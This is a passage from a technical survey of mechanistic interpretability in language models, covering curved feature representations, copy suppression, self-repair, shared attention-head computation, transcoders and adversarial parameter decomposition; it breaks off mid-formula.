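T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open-weight models. In the stronger models, the averages for different counts follow a smooth curve, and three dimensions capture 94 to 98% of the variance between them. How well a model breaks lines depends on more than its size. Pythia-410m predicts 63.8% of the line breaks correctly, compared with 19.7% for the larger GPT-2-XL.

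This is only a partial replication, because T-Tech did not intervene on the curve. The count was also easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, whereas in Haiku it was easiest to read in the first two layers. One possible reason is that every line in T-Tech's texts had a 150-character limit. The number of characters so far therefore determines the number remaining, so a probe can't distinguish which of the two a layer represents.

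### Features that are planes or curves

In both cases, the information that a module reads or writes occupies a plane or a larger subspace, and no single direction in it is enough. A module that read only $\cos(w_k a)$ could not distinguish $a$ from $-a$, which have the same cosine, and could not compute the cosine of a sum.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) distinguish features that need several dimensions from collections of simpler features. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts. Dog breeds with one direction each would be an example of parts that are never active together, because a dog has only one breed.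 The circle for the days of the week, which they found in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, doesn't split in either way, because its two coordinates depend on each other and most days need both.

Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to splitting. To test for independence, they look for the rotation that minimizes the mutual information between the parts. They also propose a revised form of superposition, in which the stream is a sum $\sum_i V_i f_i$. Each $f_i$ is a low-dimensional vector instead of a number, and the matrices $V_i$ write to subspaces that are almost perpendicular.

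A matrix can also read or write such a subspace, but the subspace alone no longer fully specifies the feature. The boundary heads need a linear map that slides the count curve along itself, moving every count forward by the same amount. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most strongly curved lines don't allow such a map, but curves built from sines and cosines do. Another curve through the same six dimensions might store the counts equally well but not allow the map these heads need.

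The shape also matters for interventions. Researchers often steer a model by adding a multiple of one fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday would be only 22% as far from the centre as the days themselves. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that moving along the curve shifted the model's prediction from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while moving in a straight line made it jump between days that are not adjacent. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar distortion for a model that predicts numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. Straight-line steering from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the distribution too wide when its mean reached 500, while following the curve largely preserved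 its width.

Single directions can still describe a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found ten learned directions that each respond to a range of counts. The ranges overlap, so about two directions are active at a time, and together the ten closely reconstruct the curve. This description agrees with the curve description, but it needs many more pieces and connections to explain what a boundary head does with a single rotation.

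### A circle that the model does not add on

The question "What month is six months after August?" uses the same numbers as the clock example for modular addition, and language models represent months on a circle. Engels and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for days and months in this kind of calculation. These models may therefore add by rotating the circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 8 and 6 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and only then converts 14 into February. Using DAS, they located the addition in the layer 18 MLP at the last token. Just before this MLP, they could change the month or the number of months to add with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the month fell by about 80 points, but they could change the result almost perfectly. Yet a circle of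 months for the result appeared at that token only in layers 22 to 25.

The best evidence comes from patching results from one task into another. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Sums such as 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both correspond to September. A search such as DAS can find directions that work only for the task it was trained on, but they trained each search on one task, so the transfer between tasks is harder to explain this way.

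The addition itself still uses circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, which form groups that each compute the sum for one period and write it to the matching plane. The neurons in Llama differ from those in GPT-2 in having two read vectors, $r$ and $s$, and each adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(r^\top x)\,(s^\top x)\, w$$

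to the stream, where SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. When $r^\top x$ is well above zero, SiLU barely changes it, so the neuron roughly multiplies its two readings, as the trigonometric identities require.

The circle of months exists and remains visible at the token that names the month. The model may still use it to identify the month before the addition, but these results count against the idea that the model adds by rotating the circle. The account of the addition is incomplete. To steer the answers through the planes for these periods, Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times its natural size, which suggests that later layers also rely on information outside those planes.

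## Does one head perform one computation?

Llama-3.1-8B splits month addition across 28 neurons, so a single neuron is too small a unit to describe that computation. Attention heads are larger, and labels such as "name-mover head" suggest that each head has one job. The most thorough evidence for this view comes from head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name-movers in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

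### A head that suppresses copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) argues that head 10.7 has one main role on all kinds of text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head lowers that token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its logit leaves more probability for "war".

1. Earlier modules write along the unembedding direction of "love" at the position of "and".
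2. The head's query reads this direction, and its keys read the identities of earlier tokens. The QK map matches the two, so the head attends to "love".
3. The value matrix reads the identity of "love", and the head writes along the negative of that token's unembedding direction at "and".

The second and third steps can be checked against the weights. Let $u_s$ be the unembedding vector of token $s$, and let $e_t$ be the output of the first MLP layer for token $t$ on its own, which identifies tokens in GPT-2 small better than the embedding does. The attention score $u_s^\top W_{QK}\, e_t$ should be highest when $s$ and $t$ are the same token, and it is for 95.72% of the vocabulary. The head's effect on a token's own logit, $u_t^\top W_{OV}\, e_t$, should be strongly negative. For 84.70% of tokens, it is among the ten most negative effects on any logit.

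GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head could be matching identical tokens. To check this, McDougall and colleagues replaced $u_s$ with $e_s$ on the query side. The match became much weaker, which suggests the query reads predictions rather than the identity of the current token.

They then tested the account on OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, by sampling from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. In 80% of the sample, the head attended strongly to a token that earlier layers were predicting and lowered that token's logit.

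To estimate how much of the head's effect this explains, they removed everything else from its output. They kept the output from an earlier token only if that token was among the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They measured the change in the model's predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If $D_{\text{restricted}}$ is the average divergence from the normal model after this edit, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is the divergence after mean-ablating the head's direct effect, the share explained is

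$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}} = 76.9\%.$$

Head 10.7's score of 76.9% is the highest, but it is less exceptional than it seems, because similar restrictions also preserve more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. The score also depends on the measure. The restricted head reproduces 82% of the original head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% of the absolute changes in loss on individual tokens.

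The test also leaves the head's attention weights unchanged, so it doesn't check what determines them. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the unembedding directions of the context tokens, they recovered 25% of the effect. Including related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitting a scale and an offset for each token raised this to 61%. The query therefore also reads something else, which they could not identify.

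Even so, the account explains several apparent roles as one. In the IOI task, the head lowers the logit of the correct name because the name-movers have already predicted it. On repeated random tokens, it lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would promote. Researchers had described these behaviours separately, and studying either task alone would not have shown what they have in common.

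### Self-repair

Copy suppression also helps explain why removing all three name-movers reduces the logit difference in the IOI task by only 5%. Without them, there is no longer a strong prediction of "Mary" for head 10.7 to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to head 10.7 and the other negative name-mover, 11.10.

The backup name-movers, by contrast, attend less to "Mary" when the name-movers copy it. Without the name-movers, they attend to it more and copy it themselves. It isn't clear what signal normally suppresses this attention. Removing the unembedding direction of "Mary" from the name-movers' output makes little difference to most backup heads, so they must respond mainly to some other part of that output.

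In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found this effect in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction. The total effect is how much that logit changes when one ablates the layer and lets later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes some of the input to later layers.

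Later layers compensated for the ablated ones. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top prediction also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

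$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount varies greatly from token to token. It is usually partial, but sometimes the ablation even improves the prediction.

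### Causes of self-repair

Some self-repair requires no response from any later module. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

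Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough figure because the measurements are noisy.

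Another cause is that some MLP neurons partly cancel what earlier modules write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect on a given token, but they differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

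It isn't clear why models have backup heads. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause might be dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally disrupt parts of a network, which would have a similar effect.

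Rushing and Nanda discuss a different idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a running guess at the next token. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first one does it and signals that it is done. Removing that head leaves the task for a later one. In support of this, the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names on ordinary text even when all heads are intact, and they begin to copy names when they receive the stream that the name-movers normally read. However, Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that self-repair does not occur for previous-token and induction heads, so the hypothesis may apply only to some tasks.

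### What ablating one head measures

Ablating a head shows how well the model performs without it, after everything else has adjusted. This can greatly understate what the head does in a normal run. For example, a name-mover head may supply much of the evidence for "Mary" and still seem dispensable, because a backup head takes over when it is ablated.

The direct effect isn't always a better measure, though. In the example with the cancelling neuron, the head's direct effect is 1, but 0.3 fairly describes its net effect on the logit. How to interpret an ablation result therefore depends on whether later modules replaced the head's contribution or stopped cancelling it.

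Researchers can separate these cases by holding later modules and the normalisation fixed, or by ablating a head together with its likely substitutes. Rushing and Nanda also advise against zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream the most. They are less worried about circuit searches, which only need to determine whether a head matters. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will seldom hide them, but it can change whether a borderline head is judged to matter.

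### One head with several uses

A head can also contribute to different computations in different texts, as GPT-2 small's induction heads do in repeated passages and in the IOI task.

If each pattern needed its own rank-one part of the QK map, a head in GPT-2 small could recognise at most 64 patterns. Franco and Crovella point out that a pattern can instead use a combination of a few parts, and 64 parts form 2,016 different pairs. Patterns that share a part interfere with each other, but this does little harm if they rarely occur together. Franco and Crovella propose that training keeps the patterns needed for any one task nearly perpendicular, while patterns from different tasks may overlap.

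*Beyond Components* reports evidence that heads combine separate functions. It splits heads and MLP layers into singular directions and finds independent computations superposed within a single module, including in the IOI task.

Comparisons between tasks suggest that heads are more specialised than whole MLP layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for pairs of tasks in several models. With one method of finding circuits, the two circuits in a pair shared 11 to 31% of their combined modules. Most of the shared modules were MLP layers, while heads appeared mainly in the parts specific to one task, at least in larger circuits. This is partly because an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons that could each serve a different task. A head that appears in only one of the two circuits may also be used in a third task.

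Even strong evidence from one set of prompts may not show that a head has a general role. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined heads that pass three common tests: removing the head damages a behaviour, its activation linearly encodes the relevant information, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. These heads often failed a fourth test, which required their activation to carry the same computation to another prompt.

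### One computation in several heads

Some functions require more than one head if a later module reads the result linearly. The simplest is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose a head's attention and values depend only on the bits, not their order. On the input 00, it outputs the value vector $v_0$, and on 11 it outputs $v_1$. On 01 and 10, it outputs a weighted average of $v_0$ and $v_1$, which lies on the line between them. A linear reader that has the same output at both ends of a line also has that output everywhere in between, so it can't compute XOR from this head. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, attribute this argument to Viswanathan.

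Two heads are enough. Suppose one head gives each 1 nine times as much weight as each 0, and the other does the reverse. If both read the bit's value but write it with opposite signs, their outputs are as follows.

| Input | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first head approximates "at least one bit is 1", and the second approximates the negative of "both bits are 1". Only their sum distinguishes the inputs with exactly one 1. Hsu and Xu prove that one layer needs at least $n$ heads to compute the XOR of $n$ bits with a linear reader. This limit depends on the reader being linear, because a neural network applied to a single head's output can compute almost any function, given enough dimensions or numerical precision.

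In models without MLP layers, a second head can also cancel errors such as "keep … in bay", which one head alone can't avoid. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a small model in which the second head cancels the first head's contribution to a logit for every source token except one. Someone who studied only the second head would see it suppress a token for no apparent reason.

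Trained language models also show signs of computation shared across heads. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several heads together build the character-count curve. In GPT-2 small, Wang's group of 30 heads matters far more for copying than its five induction heads alone. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides weight matrices into learned pieces, found no query or key piece confined to one head, though this is only weak evidence that the heads compute something together.

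### Independent factors, shared heads

In a language model, it is hard to tell whether a head that is hard to interpret serves several computations, contributes to a larger one, or is the wrong unit to study. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on sequences for which the correct computation is known. Several hidden variables, called factors, generate each sequence. To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the state of every factor and update each estimate independently.

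Five factors with three possible states each have $3^5 = 243$ joint states, so a distribution over all of them needs 242 dimensions, because the probabilities sum to one. Keeping a separate distribution for each factor takes only $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers keep separate distributions when the factors are conditionally independent, and that the subspaces for different factors become perpendicular during training. When noise or dependencies make separate estimates inaccurate, the models gradually use more dimensions.

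The usual method updates such estimates one token at a time, but an attention layer processes all earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the first attention layer carries out a parallel, partial version of the update. Later layers then refine it.

With the factors in separate subspaces, one might expect a separate head to update each. The study presented at ICML found that this need not happen. If $P_f$ projects onto the subspace of factor $f$, and $\Delta_f(i)$ is the update that this factor needs at position $i$, the layer has to satisfy

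$$P_f \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_{OV,h}\, x_j = \Delta_f(i).$$

Each factor has one such condition, which applies to the sum of the heads' contributions. If one head's contribution changes and another's changes by the opposite amount, the update stays the same. The task therefore doesn't determine what each head contributes.

For example, suppose factor 1 needs weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two earlier tokens, and factor 2 needs 0.3 and 0.7. A head's gain for a factor is the number by which its OV map multiplies the information it writes to that factor's subspace. The table shows two ways to produce the same updates.

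| | Specialised heads | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of head A | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Attention of head B | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Gains of A and B for factor 1 | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Gains of A and B for factor 2 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Combined weights for factor 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Combined weights for factor 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |

In the shared version, neither head's attention pattern matches the pattern required for either factor. The study proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the attention patterns with what the OV maps write to a given subspace. The corresponding calculation in the example multiplies each head's attention weights by its gain for a factor and adds the results. This gives the last two rows of the table, which are the same for both versions.

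The trained models divided the work among their heads in different ways. Some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on one, and some contributed to several. The division depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the process that generated the sequences. Some factors may require more than one head. If a factor needs positive weights on some tokens and negative weights on others, a head with a single gain can't supply both, because softmax weights are always positive, but two heads with gains of opposite sign can.

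Heads can also start out unspecialised and separate later. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) derives this in a theoretical model of training, where different heads align with different signals one after another, following an initial phase without specialisation. The model is meant to capture this pattern in real transformers, where many heads remain redundant.

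The experiments with known factors show that a model can represent factors in separate subspaces without computing them in separate modules, so claims about representations and claims about computations need different tests. In both versions of the example, patching factor 1's subspace after the attention layer changes only the estimate for factor 1. Ablating head A affects only factor 1 if the heads are specialised, but disrupts the updates of both factors if the heads update them jointly. The experiments with known factors used synthetic sequences, so they don't show how often language models share heads between factors in this way.

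## What could replace heads and neurons as the units?

Heads and neurons are the units a transformer's architecture provides, but a computation may need several of them or only part of one. To find units that fit computations better, some researchers train a substitute for part of the model, some split the model's own weight matrices, and others train a new model in which fewer parts can interact.

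| Unit | Reads | Writes | Relation to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder unit | one direction of an MLP layer's input | one direction per MLP layer that it helps to replace | imitates the output of MLP layers |
| Weight piece | one direction of a matrix's input | one direction of the matrix's output | adds up with other pieces to the original matrix |
| Neuron in a weight-sparse model | a few coordinates of the stream | a few coordinates of the stream | belongs to a different model |

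### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP layer, usually with more units than the layer has neurons. Only a few of its units are active at any position. On a stream vector $x$, unit $i$ has the strength $a_i = g(e_i^\top x + b_i)$, and the transcoder outputs

$$\hat y = \sum_i a_i\, d_i .$$

Like a neuron, the unit has a read vector, $e_i$, and a write vector, $d_i$. Training usually reduces the squared difference between $\hat y$ and the layer's true output while limiting the number of active units. A unit can therefore respond to something narrower and easier to name than a neuron does.

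Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model. Each of its units reads the stream at one layer but has a separate write vector for that layer and for every later one. The output of MLP layer $m$ then becomes

$$\hat y^{(m)} = \sum_{\ell \le m} \sum_i a_i^{(\ell)}\, d_i^{(\ell \to m)} .$$

If several layers would otherwise pass the same feature along, one cross-layer unit can stand for the whole chain, which shortens the circuit.

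The method produces an attribution graph, which describes how the model processes one prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. Each unit's input is then a linear function of what earlier units wrote. Ignoring normalisation, a source unit $s$ contributes $a_s\, e_t^\top d_s$ to the input of a later unit $t$ at the same position. If the signal passes through a head that attends from position $i$ to position $j$, the contribution is $a_s\, A_{ij}\, e_t^\top W_{OV}\, d_s$. These are the virtual weights from the start of this account, multiplied by the source's activation and, for the path through a head, by the attention weight.

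The library *circuit-tracer* computes such direct effects for models that already have transcoders. Its graphs contain the active units, the input tokens, the output logits and error nodes, which hold the part of an MLP layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. An effect traced to an error node has a known size but no explanation. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the study, reports that the model with its largest cross-layer transcoder in place agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps.

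Fixing the attention patterns leaves out a different part of the mechanism. The graph can show that a head moved "Mary" to the end of a sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary". In the IOI circuit, the graph would omit the main effect of the inhibition heads, which is to change the name-movers' queries. In an induction circuit, it would omit the match between the current token and the earlier one.

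Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to attention layers in 2025. The algebra makes this possible, because if the stream is a sum of features with strengths $a_s$ and directions $f_s$, an attention score is a sum over pairs of features,

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{s,t} a_s(i)\, a_t(j)\; f_s^\top W_{QK}\, f_t ,$$

and one can ask which pairs made the score high. But according to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, their approach doesn't provide units that span several heads.

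Larger transcoders also tend to split features. A unit for closing brackets might be replaced by separate units for closing brackets in code, in mathematics and in ordinary prose. Splitting improves the reconstruction even if the model has a single mechanism for all three. In a comparison on a four-layer model, 57.0% of the active units in a transcoder with about 4,000 units had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000. At the extreme, a transcoder could have one unit for each training example and reproduce the layer's output without revealing anything about how the layer computes it.

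### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids a substitute by describing the model's own matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, who wrote *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces leave over. Piece $c$ takes the dot product of the matrix's input with its read vector $V_c$ and adds that multiple of its write vector $U_c$ to the matrix's output. For a query, key or value matrix, the piece reads from the residual stream and writes into the head's internal vectors. For an attention output matrix or the second matrix of an MLP layer, it writes into the stream.

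The singular value decomposition also gives a sum of this form, but its directions must be perpendicular, so it can't have more parts than the matrix has dimensions. Weight pieces have neither restriction. If a matrix reads from three directions in one plane, 120 degrees apart, each direction can have its own piece. The singular value decomposition would describe that plane with two perpendicular directions, which can match at most one of the three.

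A matrix has infinitely many such decompositions, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which only a few pieces matter at any position. They count a piece as unimportant on an input only if removing it, wholly or partly, together with any combination of the other unimportant pieces, leaves the model's output unchanged.

Any subset of the unimportant pieces must be removable, not just all of them at once. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the logit by 3, so both count as important. The rule also excludes invented pieces. Suppose a matrix $W$ is split into $W$, $W$ and $-W$, with the first piece declared important only on one text and the second only on another. On each text, the important piece alone gives the correct output, and the three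 pieces have the correct sum. But removing only the third piece leaves both copies of $W$, which doubles the output. A decomposition that memorised separate texts would fail in the same way.

### The five losses

A second neural network predicts an importance $g_{n,c}$ between 0 and 1 for each piece $c$ at each text position $n$. To test the predictions, the method multiplies every piece by a mask

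$$m_{n,c} = g_{n,c} + (1 - g_{n,c})\, r_{n,c}, \qquad 0 \le r_{n,c} \le 1 .$$

A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1, depending on $r$. The leftover matrix $\Delta$ always has importance 0. Training then adjusts the pieces and the importance network to minimise

$$\tfrac12 L_{\text{adv}} + \tfrac12 L_{\text{random}} + 2\cdot10^{-4} L_{\text{few}} + 10^{-4} L_{\text{rare}} + 10^{7} L_{\Delta} .$$

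The first two terms measure how far the masked model's predictions diverge from the original's. The values of $r$ are random for $L_{\text{random}}$, while for $L_{\text{adv}}$ an optimiser adjusts them to make the divergence as large as possible. Random masks alone are too lenient a test, because a few combinations can be harmful even if the average one does little damage. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition because of $L_{\text{adv}}$.

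The third term is the total importance per position,

$$L_{\text{few}} = \frac1N \sum_{n,c} g_{n,c}^{\,p},$$

where $N$ is the number of positions and $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 costs 0.01 at first and 0.40 at the end, so the penalty gradually approaches a count of the pieces with any importance at all.

The fourth term discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs. With $s_c = \sum_n g_{n,c}^{\,p}$, it is

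$$L_{\text{rare}} = \frac1N \sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

If a piece matters at eight positions, four for one purpose and four for another, splitting it in two leaves $L_{\text{few}}$ unchanged but reduces the sum in $L_{\text{rare}}$ from $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ to $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed pieces that did one thing when the input pointed strongly along the read vector and something else when it pointed the opposite way.

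The last term, $L_\Delta$, is the average squared entry of the leftover matrices. Its large coefficient forces the pieces to add up almost exactly to the original weights.

Requiring a decomposition to resist the optimiser perfectly would be too strict. Suppose that 100 inactive circuits each shift a logit by 0.02, half of them up and half down. Their total effect is zero, but an optimiser that removed only the negative half would raise the logit by 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same $r$ for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. The optimiser can then exploit flaws that recur across texts, but has less opportunity to exploit noise in any one text.

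### A language model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a 67-million-parameter language model that they had trained on the Pile, a varied collection of text. The model has four layers, a 768-dimensional residual stream and six heads per layer. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these remained live, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. On average, a position uses 205 pieces, or about 2% of the live ones.

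The table compares the original model's loss with that of several decomposed versions, all without the leftover matrices. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached each version's loss.

| Version | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
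| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the pieces are nearly the same as the original weights, as the last loss term requires. The pieces marked important at each position describe the model much more roughly. Keeping only those pieces raises the loss by 0.23, to the level the model had reached after 11.8% of its training. The description therefore misses most of what the model learned in the remaining 88%, even though the absolute increase in loss seems small.

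The decomposition also falls well short of its own standard for removable pieces. After 20 steps of optimisation, the masks make the predictions diverge from the original model's by 0.83. The divergence rises to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. For comparison, uniform guesses over the vocabulary would diverge by at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore have a very large effect. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how resistant to such masks a useful decomposition must be, but they expect that better training could make it substantially more resistant.

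Based on its published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It can also use later tokens as well as earlier ones. It predicts which pieces matter on a text, but the explanation of why they matter has to come from the pieces and the activations they read.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the weight pieces to preserve the model's predictions, but trained transcoders for the same model to preserve the output of each layer. This difference complicates their initial comparison, which seemed to clearly favor the pieces. When they replaced all four MLP layers, the pieces increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder with the same number of active units. They found the same when they adjusted for the number of write vectors or counted parameters instead of units.

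They then trained transcoders on the model's predictions as well. In one version, each transcoder received the stream from the original model, and in another, the stream included the errors of earlier transcoders. The pieces no longer generally did better than the transcoders. With original inputs and an average of 16 active units per layer, single-layer transcoders increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the pieces.

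However, the transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Those trained on original inputs increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained one another's errors. Those trained with errors increased it by 1.6 to 2.2 on original inputs. The pieces increased the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition. The likely reason is that transcoders trained together learn to correct one another's mistakes, which lowers the loss without making any of them a better account of the layer it replaces.

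Weight pieces also seem less prone to splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, and between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens in every case. The number of active transcoder units, however, grew roughly in proportion to the number available. In a second test, only 2.7% of pieces had several close matches in a larger decomposition. This is weaker evidence, because pieces from separate decompositions often have no close match, whether or not they have split.

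In a test of how coherent the units are, a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't activate a unit from several that did. Pieces with importance above 0.1 did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the model's predictions. The main arguments for pieces are therefore that they are stable and that they cover attention layers, which ordinary transcoders don't.

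### One previous-token mechanism in several heads

In the four-layer model, head 1 of layer 1 (counting from zero) gives the previous token about 60% of its attention. Researchers using the usual method would label it the previous-token head, even though other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens.

The query matrix for the whole layer consists of six blocks, one per head. A query piece has a single read vector $V_{Q,c}$ for all of them, while its write vector has a separate part $U^h_{Q,c}$ for each head $h$. Key pieces have the same structure. Leaving out the leftover matrices and the usual scaling, the attention score in head $h$ is

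$$\sum_{c,c'} \left(V_{Q,c}^\top x_i\right) \left( (U^h_{Q,c})^\top R_{j-i}\, U^h_{K,c'} \right) \left(V_{K,c'}^\top x_j\right),$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation that encodes the distance between the two positions. The outer factors are what the two pieces read, and they are the same for every head. The middle factor depends on the head and the distance, but not on the text. Layer 1 has 15 live query pieces and 48 live key pieces, so each head's score comes from at most 720 pairs of live pieces.

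Query piece 316 and key piece 329 are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Their middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in head 1 and several others. Because both pieces are active almost everywhere, the pair mostly favours nearby tokens regardless of what they are.

Removing query piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on this attention. However, piece 316 also combines with key pieces other than 329, so removing it tests more than this one pair. In a more specific experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues subtracted only the term for pieces 316 and 329 from the attention scores on individual prompts. Attention to recent tokens then disappeared in the heads that had attended strongly or moderately to them.

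These results are much better evidence for a shared mechanism than pieces having non-zero weights in several heads. The method favours shared pieces, since its penalty is smaller for one piece covering six heads than for six separate pieces. But the penalty can't make a single reading direction work for all those heads, which a shared piece needs to reproduce the model's behaviour.

The heads seem to use this shared attention to copy different information. Their OV maps read from subspaces that overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. This might help the model because a single head can read only 128 dimensions of the stream. But the differences from the random baseline are small, so the evidence that the heads copy different information is weak.

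Other pairs are more selective. Query piece 316 also combines with key piece 119, which matters on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair acts at longer distances, and the range differs between heads. Query piece 308 has a strong reading on almost any verb like "is" or "seems". It combines with one key piece for "it" and another for "there", mostly in head 3, and usually becomes important only when "it", "there" or a similar word came earlier. This fits the formula, where a large query reading contributes little without a matching key piece.

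The detector is crude and can attend from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A researcher who looked only at the pieces' best examples might have overestimated how accurately the model recognises the grammatical construction.

### Closing a bracket

To trace computations across layers, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt. If $a_c$ is the reading of piece $c$, the influence of an earlier piece $c'$ is

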